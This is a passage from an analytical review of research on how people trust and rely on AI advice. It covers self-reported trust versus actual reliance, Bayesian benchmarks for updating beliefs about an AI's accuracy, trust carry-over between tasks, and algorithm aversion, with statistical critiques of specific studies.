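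About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately. The others had to answer first, then saw it and could revise their answer. In each group, about half also saw an explanation listing the three facts that best supported the prediction. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after deciding about the last student, before they learned how many of their decisions were right.

Participants accepted 73 percent of the AI's predictions and gave it an average trust rating of 3.22 out of 5. Reported trust correlated at .25 with the agreement rate, and also at .25 with the switch rate among people who had answered before seeing the AI's prediction. Researchers often want a correlation of at least .5 or .7 before they treat two scales as measuring the same thing, so Spillner and colleagues concluded that reported trust and reliance are distinct.

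The low correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 15 decisions give only a rough measure of each participant's reliance. If every participant had the same 73 percent chance of accepting each prediction, their agreement rates would still have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the actual 12.5. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of chance, since some predictions were easier to accept than others, but much of the variation between participants may have been noise that no questionnaire could predict. The correlation of .70 between agreement and switching is not a fair comparison, because every switch to the AI's answer also counts as an agreement.

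Better evidence comes from factors that affected one measure without detectably affecting the other. Participants who said they knew more about universities reported more trust in the AI but did not rely on it more. Explanations raised average reported trust from 3.20 to 3.34 among people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 among people who saw the prediction immediately. The explanations had no detectable effect on over-reliance in either group. A designer who looked only at the questionnaire might keep or drop the explanations because of a change in reported trust that came with no detectable change in over-reliance.

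Having to answer before seeing the prediction, by contrast, had no overall effect on reported trust but increased over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues report this increase in their introduction and results, but in their abstract they write only that they found no evidence of a reduction. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 58 percent higher among people who answered first (log-odds coefficient 0.46, p = .001). For example, if half the people who saw the prediction immediately accepted a wrong one, about 61 percent of those who answered first would.

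This was unexpected, since Buçinca and colleagues had found in 2021 that asking for an answer first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's prediction. The result rests on four wrong predictions, the same four for everyone, and participants had nothing to lose by accepting them, so it does not show that answering first generally makes people more gullible. Still, it weakens the assumption that researchers can ask for a first answer, as most advice-taking experiments do, without changing the reliance they want to measure.

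### A correlation that changes sign

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a stronger connection. They showed 208 people eight claims. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict on whether it was true, the system's certainty, and two evidence documents that participants could open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Afterwards they filled in a ten-item trust questionnaire.

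Across all participants, trust correlated with use of the AI's verdicts at .425. This may be partly because four of the ten questionnaire items were about relying on the system or acting on its information, so answering them was close to predicting one's own behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation but treats the questionnaire as a measure of "subjective reliance".

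However, Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation within each group: −.35 with uncertainty explanations, −.17 with verdict explanations and −.35 with no explanation. Taken at face value, the more trusting members of each group used the AI less, even though more trusting people used it more overall.

Reported trust and acceptance of an AI's answers can be negatively correlated within each group of people but positively correlated when the groups are combined. Suppose three people in one office rate an AI 2, 3 and 4 out of 10 for trust and accept 50, 45 and 40 percent of its answers. In another office, where the manager encourages everyone to use it, three people rate it 6, 7 and 8 and accept 80, 75 and 70 percent. The correlation within each office is −1, but across all six people it is .79, because the second office is higher on both measures. Statisticians call this kind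 of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The reversal needs groups that differ a great deal on both measures, and these groups did not:

| Group | Average trust (10 to 50) | AI verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty explanation | 33.4 | 52% |
| Verdict explanation | 33.9 | 58% |
| No explanation | 32.0 | 54% |

The pooled correlation combines the correlation within groups with the correlation between the group averages:

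pooled r = r within × √[(1 − a)(1 − b)] + r between × √(ab)

Here a and b are the shares of the variation in trust and in use that come from differences between groups. The study's statistical tests imply shares of about 1 and 2 percent, so group differences could add only about .01 to the pooled correlation. If the three negative figures were right, the pooled correlation would have to be negative too. Simpson's paradox therefore can't explain these results, and at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.

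The pooled figure is probably right, since it matches the regression that Warren and colleagues report beside it. The three negative figures average −.29, the same as the correlation Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence documents. They most likely took the group figures from the analysis of evidence use and printed them with the analysis of AI use. Only the original data could settle this, but the study gives no good reason to think that people who trusted the AI more relied on it less.

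The correlation with evidence use also suggests that distrust can lead people to check advice without making them reject it. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who checks an answer and finds it correct will accept it, so a record of accepted answers will not distinguish this person from someone who accepted it on trust.

### Relying on a system one distrusts

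Students may use a system they distrust because the alternatives are worse. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as the students compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they used AI more. They worried that a teaching assistant would judge them, whereas they could ask an AI privately at any hour. One called AI "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

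It can be reasonable to ask an AI even when you trust a person more. Suppose a student values a right answer at 10 points and expects a teaching assistant to be right 90 percent of the time, an AI 70 percent and their own guess 40 percent. If the embarrassment of asking the teaching assistant is as bad as losing 4 points, that option is worth 9 − 4, or 5 points. Asking the AI is worth 7 and guessing is worth 4. The student should therefore ask the AI, even if all three expectations are accurate.

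Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may operate independently in education, but eight interviews can't establish that. The students reported their own reliance as well as their trust, so the gap is between two kinds of self-report. "Reliance" here also mostly means asking the AI, which is different from accepting its answer without checking. The interviews do identify reasons for using AI that would remain even if students judged its reliability more accurately.

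High workload can have a similar effect. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 army aviators handled four simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each. When their workload was high, they were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on. Neither their general tendency to trust automation nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left it on. But with only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of the size Spillner and colleagues found.

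Whether people use a system also depends on their self-confidence, because they compare the system with themselves. In Patton's first experiment, participants ran a simulated warehouse and used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in their own ability. If two people both rate a system 7 out of 10, the one who rates their own ability at 4 has more reason to use the system than the one who rates their own ability at 9.

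This comparison can weaken the correlation even when trust matters a great deal. Suppose that reliance depends entirely on trust minus self-confidence, that both vary equally between people, and that they correlate with each other at ρ. Then:

correlation of trust with reliance = √[(1 − ρ) ÷ 2]

If trust and self-confidence are unrelated, the result is .71. If they correlate at .5, perhaps because some people give high ratings to everything, the result falls to .5. In both cases, trust drives behaviour as strongly as self-confidence does. The same process could explain why participants who knew more about universities reported more trust in the AI but didn't rely on it more. Their knowledge may also have made them more confident in their own answers.

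### One rating for many decisions

Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression and reliance as a case-by-case judgement. Trust ratings usually cover the whole system, so a letting agent who rejects only the AI's answers about deposits can report high trust and still rely on almost none of its answers to ten questions that all happen to be about deposits.

The agreement rate also includes answers that people had already reached on their own. In the university experiment, people who answered first seem to have disagreed with the AI on only about six of the 15 students, so most of their agreement required no trust in it.

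Timing can further weaken the link between reported trust and behavior. A user might follow an AI's first 12 answers, then notice a serious mistake and reject the last three. At the end of the session, the user may report low trust despite a reliance rate of 80 percent. The rating accurately describes the user's trust at that moment, but the user made most of the decisions before noticing the mistake.

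Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, avoided this by asking for a trust rating after every problem and comparing it with the next decision. Doctors made 30 diagnoses from lists of symptoms, answering first, then seeing a simulated AI's advice, and finally learning the right answer. They accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, when they reported higher trust. When a doctor disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the doctor accepted its diagnosis 26 percent of the time if trust was high and 8 percent otherwise. When the AI was right, doctors rejected its diagnosis 68 percent of the time if trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

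These differences look much larger than a correlation of .15 would suggest. Some of the gap, though, may come from some doctors being more trusting throughout, rather than from changes in each doctor's trust. The experiment had only 20 doctors in each condition.

People may also infer how much they trust a system from how much they have used it. A participant who has just accepted 12 of 15 predictions may conclude that they must have trusted the AI and rate it accordingly. Patton also cites Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that depending on automation increases trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. Either effect would strengthen the correlation between ratings and behaviour. When researchers collect the rating only at the end, as Warren and colleagues did, even a strong correlation can't show that trust caused the reliance.

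### What self-reports are still good for

To learn how often an AI's mistakes end up in people's decisions, researchers must record those decisions. The agreement rate is enough to predict how closely an organisation's decisions will follow the system. To find out whether the advice changed anyone's mind, researchers need the switch rate, which requires people to answer once before they see the advice. Spillner and colleagues suggest using this procedure to study how people's judgement complements the AI's, then testing the final product as people will use it.

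Some researchers try to infer trust from how closely people watch a system. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring, mostly measured by eye movements, after excluding a study in which people had to click for more information. This is stronger than the correlation between trust and reliance, but it comes from two studies with 41 people in total. Eye tracking lets researchers follow attention continuously without interrupting the task with questions.

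Behaviour is a poor substitute for asking people about their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate users' trust ratings from their behaviour during each problem, using both simple rules and trained models, but could not reliably identify moments of high or low trust. When the AI responded to low ratings with reasons for its advice, and to high ratings with reasons against it, inappropriate reliance fell by up to 38 percent.

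People can also rate a system as poor and still follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61 percent of the final trials. An observer who saw only their behaviour would have concluded that most of them were fairly satisfied with it.

Patton points out that an operator who distrusts a system but has to depend on it may feel more stress and watch it more closely, which leaves less attention for other tasks. So two operators could rely on the same automation equally often while one finds the job much harder.

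Self-reports also help predict what people will do when their options change. The students who asked an AI at 2 a.m. might stop if they could ask a teaching assistant anonymously, while students with the same record of past use who chose the AI because they trusted it might continue.

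## How beliefs change after each success and failure

Suppose a letting agent expects an AI system to be right 70 percent of the time, then sees it get a question wrong. The agent should lower that estimate by an amount that depends on the evidence behind it. One mistake should barely change an estimate based on a year of use, but it should change a guess based on the product's website a good deal. Researchers who want to know whether people learn too slowly or too quickly need a benchmark that accounts for the strength of this earlier evidence.

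### What Bayes' rule prescribes

The usual benchmark assumes the system has a fixed but unknown chance of being right on each question. It represents the user's starting belief as a set of imagined past observations. If the starting belief is p0 and carries the weight of S observations, the user begins as if they had seen S × p0 right answers and S × (1 − p0) wrong ones. With p0 = 70 percent and S = 10, that means seven right answers and three wrong ones.

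Formally, the user's belief about the system's accuracy, x, is a beta distribution. Its density is proportional to xᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹, where a = S × p0 and b = S × (1 − p0). A system with accuracy x produces a given run of c successes and f failures with probability xᶜ × (1 − x)ᶠ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which simply adds c to the first exponent and f to the second. The mean of the new distribution is the chance the user should give to the next answer being right:

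belief = (S × p0 + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

After one success, the agent's belief rises from 70 percent to 8 ÷ 11, or 72.7 percent. One failure would instead lower it to 7 ÷ 11, or 63.6 percent. The failure has more than twice the effect because it is more surprising to someone who expected success. A larger reaction to failure therefore isn't a bias in itself.

Even an ideal updater can stay badly calibrated for some time. If the agent's system is right on only three of the next ten questions, the formula gives (7 + 3) ÷ 20, or 50 percent, which is 20 points above the system's true accuracy of 30 percent. The estimate would be 37 percent with a weaker starting belief (S = 2) and 63 percent with a stronger one (S = 50). A user whose belief has hardly moved after ten trials may therefore be updating perfectly.

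Conservative updating means moving in the right direction but less than Bayes' rule prescribes. It can take different forms, which are hard to tell apart at first but have different consequences later. A user might make half of each change that the rule prescribes, or might count each outcome as only half an observation. For an agent who starts at 70 percent with S = 10 and uses a system that is right 30 percent of the time, the results are:

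| How the agent updates | Belief after 10 trials | Belief after 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 50% | 34% |
| By half of each Bayesian step | 60% | 52% |
| By counting each outcome as half an observation | 57% | 37% |

The agent who counts each observation as half eventually learns the system's accuracy but needs twice as many trials. The agent who takes half-steps never gets below 50 percent. An experiment with ten trials can show that people update their beliefs slowly, but it is unlikely to show which of these two patterns they follow.

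### How fast people update

Biswas and colleagues compared people with this benchmark in their three-task experiment. The AI was right on 30 percent of grammar questions, 60 percent of travel problems and 90 percent of image questions. Each of the 240 participants did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order and the AI's mistakes at random points. After every trial, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then gave a new estimate.

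Participants' initial beliefs were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation. Those who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

The formula needs a value of S for each person, and people can't be expected to know theirs. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues therefore asked participants to imagine that the AI's next answer was correct and say what they would then believe, and to do the same for an incorrect answer. Under the formula, these two imagined beliefs differ by 1 ÷ (S + 1), so:

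S = 1 ÷ (belief after a success − belief after a failure) − 1

If a participant answers 72.7 and 63.6 percent, the gap between the answers is one eleventh, which gives S = 10. A gap of 20 points gives S = 4, which indicates that the participant expects to learn a lot from a single answer.

Biswas and colleagues then related each change in reported belief to the change that Bayes' rule prescribed. A slope of 1 would mean that people changed their beliefs by the full prescribed amount, and a slope of 0 that they didn't respond to outcomes. The slope was 0.52 (standard error 0.06), so people changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by about half the prescribed amount.

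This estimate depends heavily on the two imagined beliefs. Many participants gave answers that no value of S could produce, such as expecting more of the AI after a failure, and the strictest analysis could use only 343 of the 720 blocks of ten trials. Looser rules allowed up to 656 blocks and gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49. The benchmark's first step is also the participant's own forecast of how they would react, so part of the shortfall may come from people overestimating how much one outcome will sway them. Random errors in S would lower the slope too, because errors in the prescribed change weaken its relation to the actual change.

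The scripted accuracy of the grammar task also makes its results harder to interpret. Participants had to judge whether a sentence was correct, and random guessing would be right half the time, so an AI that is right 30 percent of the time does worse than chance. Someone who assumes that no such product exists will never estimate its accuracy below 50 percent, however many mistakes they see. This person looks stubborn compared with the beta benchmark, although they are reasoning well from a sensible assumption. That assumption can't fully explain the conservative updating, since Biswas and colleagues found it in the other two tasks as well.

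### Reports that do not move

An average slope of a half could mean that everyone makes half-sized changes, or that some reports change fully and others not at all. In August 2026 Biswas and colleagues went back to the same data to separate these possibilities. As noted earlier, 67.3 percent of reports did not move after an outcome, and another 9 percent moved by less than five points. The slope rose as they removed the unmoved reports:

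| Reports included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All reports | 0.494 |
| Without the blocks that "no change" described best | 0.682 |
| Only blocks with at least two changes | 0.719 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.949 |

Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding from the last row that people who update at all do so almost perfectly, because the row includes only reports that changed, and the size of the change is what it is meant to measure. For example, a participant might see four failures in a row, each of which should lower her belief by about 4 points. If her belief falls by only 2 points each time, and she doesn't move the slider until it is 4 points out, her reports change by 0, 4, 0 and 4 points. If researchers keep only the reports that changed, she appears to follow Bayes' rule exactly, even though she is learning at half the prescribed rate.

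The sizes of the changes fit this kind of saving up. When people changed their reports, those who had started from the same belief ended about 19 points higher after a success than after a failure. Under the formula, the difference for someone with S = 10 should be 9 points on the first trial and 5 on the tenth. But people with weaker starting beliefs should make larger changes even without saving up, so the pattern doesn't establish that saving up occurred.

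Besides rounding and tiredness, the design of the slider can keep people from changing their reported estimates. In *Further perceptions of probability* (Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg, 2024), sixty people, mostly students, watched 2,000 draws of coloured rings from a box and estimated the share of blue rings after each draw. One group had to drag a slider and then click a button to change their estimate, but could repeat the old one with a single click. For the other group, the slider followed the mouse. Estimates stayed the same for about 25 draws on average in the first group and about 6 in the second, but the groups' average accuracy did not differ detectably. Among people who knew that the contents of the box might change, those with the harder slider were more accurate, with an average error of 16 points compared with 26 for the others. People can evidently keep track of a probability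 without changing the estimate they report.

However, some participants in the AI experiment probably did fail to learn. Those who never changed their reported estimates in 30 trials began with an average error of about 30 points, much like everyone else, and finished with the same error, while the others reduced theirs to 21. Both groups saw equally surprising outcomes, so the first group can't have kept their estimates because they were already accurate. They either learned nothing or didn't report what they had learned.

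Participants' choices could help show whether an unchanged report reflects an unchanged belief. A participant who reports 70 percent throughout but stops letting the AI answer after several failures has learned something that the slider doesn't show. The reanalysis found that participants changed their reports about as often after using the AI (30 percent of trials) as after answering themselves (33 percent), but it did not model beliefs and choices together, which this test would require.

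Biswas and colleagues also fitted 18 learning rules to each block of ten trials. In the main comparison, "no change" best described 35.5 percent of the blocks, and the standard Bayesian rule best described fewer than 1 percent. These labels are not very reliable. On data simulated from the "no change" rule, the same procedure identified the right rule only 60 percent of the time, and it did much worse on data from most of the other rules. It also favours simple rules when there is little data, and no rule is simpler than "no change".

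### When reliability may change

The formula gives old and recent outcomes equal weight. That is right if the system's reliability never changes, but when a provider updates software without notice, users have good reason to give recent outcomes more weight.

People do seem to give them more weight. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed partway through without warning.

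The rules that described these estimates best were versions of the delta rule, in which people close a constant fraction, α, of the gap between their belief and the latest outcome:

new belief = old belief + α × (outcome − old belief)

Here the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Bayes' rule for a fixed reliability has the same form, except that the fraction shrinks with experience. For S = 10, the fraction is one eleventh on the first trial and one twentieth on the tenth. With a constant fraction, old outcomes gradually lose influence, so the user's belief keeps responding to changes in reliability even after many trials.

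The most successful version combined two learners. After each outcome, the slow one closes perhaps 3 percent of the gap between its estimate and that outcome, and the fast one closes about 35 percent. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ widely, which suggests that the system has changed, in which case the person reports the fast one. From a belief of 70 percent, a single failure would lower the slow estimate to about 68 percent and the fast one to about 46 percent.

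When one rule clearly described a student best, it was the fixed-reliability Bayesian rule for no more than 9 percent of students in any condition. The figure was 4 percent even when the aid's reliability stayed at 75 percent. This shouldn't count as a failure of reasoning, because students in that condition couldn't know the reliability would stay the same.

These students reacted strongly to the latest outcome, while the participants in the AI experiment mostly left their reports unchanged. The slider may be part of the reason. Strickland and colleagues describe one that reset to 50 percent before every judgement, so even repeating an estimate took effort. Still, among the students for whom one rule clearly fit best, that rule involved no learning for between 7 and 47 percent, depending on the condition.

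### Belief, self-confidence and the choice to delegate

Whether a slow or hidden change in belief matters in practice depends on how strongly beliefs affect what people do. Someone who only wants the right answer should still let the AI answer whenever they think it is more likely than they are to be right.

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, both beliefs pushed choices in the expected direction. With self-confidence held constant, a belief in the AI 10 points higher multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21. With belief held constant, 10 more points of self-confidence multiplied the odds by about 0.86. (The paper's introduction says that self-confidence made no difference once belief was taken into account, but its abstract and regression results show that it did.)

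These effects are weak compared with those the simple rule would produce. For a participant who delegates 37 percent of the time, the model predicts that a 30-point rise in belief in the AI and a 30-point fall in self-confidence would increase delegation to about 63 percent. With the same changes, someone who followed the rule and started 30 points more confident in themselves than in the AI would go from never delegating to always delegating.

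The data hardly support ranking belief above self-confidence, although Biswas and colleagues call belief the dominant influence. The coefficients, 1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence, differ in size by little more than either one's standard error. The effect of self-confidence also grew, from −1.12 to −1.54, when the analysis included belief. This suggests that self-confident people also tended to expect more of the AI, which partly hid the effect of self-confidence when researchers analyzed it alone.

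Delegation also depended on the task. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were about three times as high for image questions as for grammar questions, and about twice as high for travel planning as for grammar. Participants may have felt less able to answer these questions themselves, or less willing to work through an itinerary. Correcting a user's belief about an AI's accuracy would not change those reasons for delegating.

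The experimenters also did not assign beliefs at random, so someone who likes AI may both rate it highly and use it often. When Biswas and colleagues controlled for general trust in automation, the effect of belief barely changed. Because the AI's mistakes were placed at random, a stronger test would compare people who happened to see several failures early with people who saw the same failures late.

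### Carry-over from one task to the next

Participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. When someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their opening belief in the next was about 3 points higher (a slope of 0.296, or 0.432 in a simpler analysis). Biswas and colleagues had stated in advance that a rational person would start afresh, with a slope of zero, and they call this result belief inertia.

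Some of this relationship could come from differences between people. An optimist who rates everything highly will have a high belief at the end of one task and at the start of the next, even if nothing the AI did in the first task affected the second belief. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with themselves, the slope fell to 0.041 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

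That second estimate is probably too low, because each person changed tasks only twice. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it with a high belief too, and then start the third task at a more normal level. From the first task change to the second, their belief at the end of the old task rises while their belief at the start of the new one falls, which looks like the opposite of carry-over.

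The tasks came in random order, which allows a better test because a participant's general optimism couldn't determine which task came first. Opening beliefs were 0.088 points higher for each extra point of accuracy in the previous task. People who had just finished the 90 percent task therefore began the next one about 5 points more optimistic than people who had just finished the 30 percent task.

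Five points is close to what a 30 percent carry-over would produce. A half-speed updater with S = 10 would finish those two tasks with beliefs 15 points apart, and 30 percent of 15 is 4.5. So at least part of the carry-over seems real, though small. But the AI was always 30 percent accurate on grammar and 90 percent accurate on images, so the difference could be due to its accuracy or to something else about the questions.

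### How much carry-over is justified

Starting afresh on a new task is rational only if a system's accuracy on one task doesn't help predict its accuracy on another. The large gaps between the three scripted accuracies do not establish this. Suppose a user might be using any of three systems, which get 10, 20 and 30 percent of grammar questions right and 70, 80 and 90 percent of image questions right, respectively. All three are far better with images, but a user who learns that theirs gets 30 percent of grammar questions right, instead of 20, should raise their expectation for images from 80 percent to 90.

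In general, the best straight-line prediction is:

justified carry-over = ρ × (spread of accuracy on the new task ÷ spread on the old task)

ρ is the correlation between accuracy on the two tasks across all the systems the user might be facing. The number of trials does not appear because a well-formed belief at the end of the first task already accounts for how little the user has seen. If the spreads are equal, a user who thinks the correlation is about 0.3 is right to carry over 3 points in 10.

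The correlations among real language models are mostly higher than that. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared models' scores on eight standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, and found an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives averages of 0.56 and 0.73 from two earlier studies. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. By these figures, participants carried over too little, if anything.

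But these averages probably overstate what one user can infer. Krakauer's models date from 2019 to 2025, and the early ones were poor at everything while the later ones were good at most things. Someone choosing between current products faces a much narrower range of ability. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, the average correlation was only 0.43, though four models are too few for a firm estimate. Some pairs of tests were also almost uncorrelated, such as a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.04. None of these figures is specific to grammar checking, trip planning and image questions.

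In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models and tested several accounts of how scores on different benchmarks relate. An account with one general ability, plus a separate ability for each benchmark, fitted the correlations better than one in which the benchmarks were independent. This is a reason for users to let a success or failure on one task change their trust in a system on other tasks, but only to the extent that the outcome reflects general ability. They also found that some ways of training a finished model further can raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another, so general ability is a poor guide to an update's effects.

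How much trust carries over from one task to another should also depend on how similar the tasks are, and people seem to know this. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a household robot, or a simulated self-driving car, succeeding or failing at two tasks. Participants rated their trust in it for three tasks they had not seen, both before and after watching. With the household robot, trust in an unseen task of the same kind ended within 0.3 points of trust in the task they had watched, on a seven-point scale. The gap was 1.8 points for a different kind of task. Trust in the different kind of task still changed a little, as it should if the machine's abilities are partly related.

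After seeing the car succeed, people also extended their trust more readily from hard manoeuvres to easy ones than from easy ones to hard ones. Soh and colleagues reproduced much of this behaviour with a Bayesian model in which evidence about one task counts towards another in proportion to their similarity. The model predicted people's trust in unseen tasks better than earlier models with a single level of trust. We can't tell from the AI experiment whether its participants made such distinctions, because its three tasks were all very different from one another.

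The scripted accuracies make it uncertain even whether a good first task should have raised or lowered participants' expectations for the later ones. A participant who knew that the three tasks had accuracies of 30, 60 and 90 percent, but not their order, should have lowered their expectations after a good first task. The remaining two tasks average 45 percent after the 90 percent task and 75 percent after the 30 percent task. This is a carry-over of minus 5 points for every 10-point increase in the first task's accuracy. Participants did not know the script and could only draw on their beliefs about AI systems in general, which the researchers did not measure.

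*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses about 19,000 judgements to examine how people generalise from an AI's answer to one question to its chances on another. The paper points out that generalising in this way can follow from Bayes' rule if people think the two answers are related. But generalising helps only if the AI's abilities are related in the way people expect. A model that is better than a rival on every question can still do worse in use if its successes encourage people to rely on it where it is weak. To find out whether users generalise too much, researchers would need to replace the script with the accuracies of real systems and vary which tasks each system does well.

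## When a failure costs more trust than a success earns

A letting agent who expects an AI system to be right 90 percent of the time should lose more trust after a wrong answer than she gains after a right one, because only the wrong answer surprises her. Under the Bayesian benchmark, a success raises an expectation p in proportion to 1 − p, and a failure lowers it in proportion to p, so:

loss from a failure ÷ gain from a success = p ÷ (1 − p)

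When a user expects a system to succeed 90 percent of the time, a failure lowers trust nine times as much as a success raises it, and at 50 percent the two changes are equal. To show that people overreact to failures, a researcher has to find a larger drop than this ratio predicts, or find that people abandon a system for a worse alternative.

### Algorithm aversion

Early evidence came from military research. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might go wrong.

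In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency and tested whether it leads people to choose a worse forecaster. In their first study, 361 people played the role of an admissions officer and forecast how well business students would rank among their classmates. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice forecasts, some saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some did both, and some did neither. Those who made or saw forecasts also saw the students' true ranks. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

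Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, and in two studies where participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Across all five studies, 83 percent of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

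Some loss of confidence in the model was deserved. In the first study, its forecasts missed by 23 percentile points on average. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would miss by about 25 if the students were spread evenly. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", so many participants probably expected something much better. The model's advantage over people was also small enough that, by chance, about a third of those who saw both sets of forecasts in this study did not see the model do better.

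The airline task is a fairer test because the human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and about nine in ten of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. People did respond to how good the model was, since seeing it perform put them off much less in this task. Converted to a correlation, the link between having seen both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model was .38 in the first study but only .12 and .15 in the airline studies.

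Still, even a weak effect in this direction is hard to justify. Someone who expected the model to be nearly perfect should lower that expectation after seeing its mistakes, but should not switch to a forecaster who makes larger ones. People who had seen the model do better were clearly less likely to choose it in the larger airline study (p = .002), but not clearly so in the smaller one (p = .11).

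The confidence ratings suggest how this happened. On average, people who had seen the model's forecasts were about as confident in the model as in the human, or more so. But most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. The model apparently had to look better than the human before most people would choose it. Participants gave these ratings after choosing, however, so some may have adjusted them to fit the choice.

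### Do people forgive humans more easily?

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. They compared people who had seen a forecaster's results with people who had seen none, using ratings from 1 to 5:

| Study | Model, results unseen | Model, results seen | Human, results unseen | Human, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
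| Students, against oneself | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Airlines, smaller study | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airlines, larger study | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, against another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

In all four studies, confidence in the model fell further than confidence in the human, which clearly fell only in the last study. But confidence in the model also started higher, so it had more room to fall. In the last row, where people began with similar confidence in the model and in another person, the drops were also similar, at 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the person. The ratings therefore don't show whether people judge algorithms by a harsher standard or expect more of them to begin with.

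High starting expectations also help reconcile algorithm aversion with its apparent opposite, because people can begin by favouring algorithms and then lose that preference through experience. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had those in the "unseen" columns above, who were also more confident in the model than in the human.

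The studies also gave people different choices. Someone who takes advice can move halfway towards it, while Dietvorst's participants had to decide in advance whether to accept all the forecasts or none. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm mainly with other people, and found a weaker preference for it when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. Dietvorst's participants also bet on the model more often when the alternative was another person's forecasts than when it was their own. If staff reject an algorithm's forecasts, their manager can't tell from that alone whether they distrust the algorithm or are confident in their own judgment.

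Self-confidence can also change while trust in the model stays the same. In another of the Dietvorst studies, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentile points of the truth, and others faced stricter rules. Those with the easier target chose the model less often. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 against 2.67).

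### Violated expectations

If the gap between expectation and outcome drives the loss of trust, researchers should be able to measure that gap directly. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a clerical post in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV with an AI system's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40 percent too low. After each rating, participants reported how closely the score matched their expectations and how much they trusted the algorithm. They rated its competence after each set of three.

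| Measure | Accurate scores | Scores too low |
|---|---|---|
| Score was unexpected (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Perceived competence (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the AI's score (0 to 100) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

Hunsicker and colleagues measure how trustworthy the system seems by its perceived competence, and trusting behaviour by the distance between the two ratings. In their statistical model, violated expectations accounted for all of accuracy's effect on trust and perceived competence, but only about 43 percent of its effect on behaviour. They suggest that the AI's score also acted as an anchor, pulling people's ratings towards it whether or not it surprised them.

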